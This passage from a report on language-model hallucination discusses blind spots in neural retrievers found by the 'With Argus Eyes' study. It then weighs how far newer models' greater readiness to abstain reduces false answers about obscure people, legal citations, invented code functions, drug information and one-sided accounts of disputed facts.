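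Systems that search a company's own documents often use a neural retriever, which converts the query and each document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are most similar to the query's. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such retrievers consistently miss certain entities in *With Argus Eyes*. For each Wikipedia subject they tested, such as a Romanesque church, they used the opening paragraph about a related subject, such as Romanesque architecture, as the query. The retriever had to rank the church's paragraph in the top 50 of 800. The other 799 paragraphs were about subjects with no direct link to the query.

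Contriever, a widely used retriever, succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for picking 50 paragraphs at random. Newer retrievers did better, but all of them persistently missed some entities. The misses were systematic, since a simple program could predict an entity's success rate fairly well from its list of numbers alone (correlations of 0.64 to 0.78). Adding background information to documents that mentioned high-risk entities improved the ranking scores of all eight retrievers.

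This is good evidence that retrievers have blind spots, but it doesn't establish that rare entities are affected more often. A low score reflects an entity's position in the retriever's embedding space, which may or may not depend on popularity. The queries were also harder than most users' questions, because they weren't required to include the entity's name. Someone who searches for the church by name will usually get better results.

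Search can't supply facts about a village choir that no website covers, although an empty result can give the model a reason to abstain. Search is more promising for disputed facts, because both accounts in every ElephantBench question have support on the web. To report both, a model would have to keep searching after finding a good answer.

### Which predictions greater caution weakens

The strongest evidence against these predictions is that newer models abstain far more often when they lack the answer. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon gives false answers to only 4% of the questions it does not get right. On HalluHard, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's flagship model without reasoning also fell from 71.8% to 58.8% between August and December 2025. The models in that comparison are now a year old, so their rates are poor estimates for current models.

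Models' caution weakens the prediction about little-known people more than it weakens the others. A model can easily abstain when asked directly where an obscure person was born, and Monperrus's results suggest that several developers had already trained their models to do so in 2025. The prediction still holds for models that tend to answer rather than abstain. Claude Fable 5.1 gives false answers to about 22% of AA-Omniscience's questions, and its rate may be similar for questions about equally obscure people.

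For cases and papers, the benefit is less certain. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on short questions than in long answers. A user who requests a legal argument with citations wants a finished product, and a model may know enough to write most of it. To be as cautious as it is on short questions, the model would have to omit individual claims or mark them as unverified. AA-Omniscience does not test that skill, so a low hallucination rate on it is only weak evidence of how often a model will hallucinate in a ten-page brief.

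An agent that runs its program will discover most invented functions and can replace them, whether or not it was cautious when it wrote them. This should reduce the number of invented functions that reach users. Running the program offers less protection against a harmful package, because installing the package may be enough to run the attacker's code.

A model that declines to answer a question about a rare drug gives no false dose, so caution could prevent much of the expected harm in medicine. But the swapped names and false guidelines suggest that a model may not detect that it lacks the information when it recognises the ending of a drug's name or accepts a guideline because the user mentioned it.

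Caution does almost nothing to prevent one-sided answers. The leading models failed on only 2% to 3% of ElephantBench's questions, so they had little to abstain on, and caution would not obviously lead a model that is confident in one account to mention another. Newer models were not consistently better either. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both accounts about five percentage points less often than GPT-5.5.
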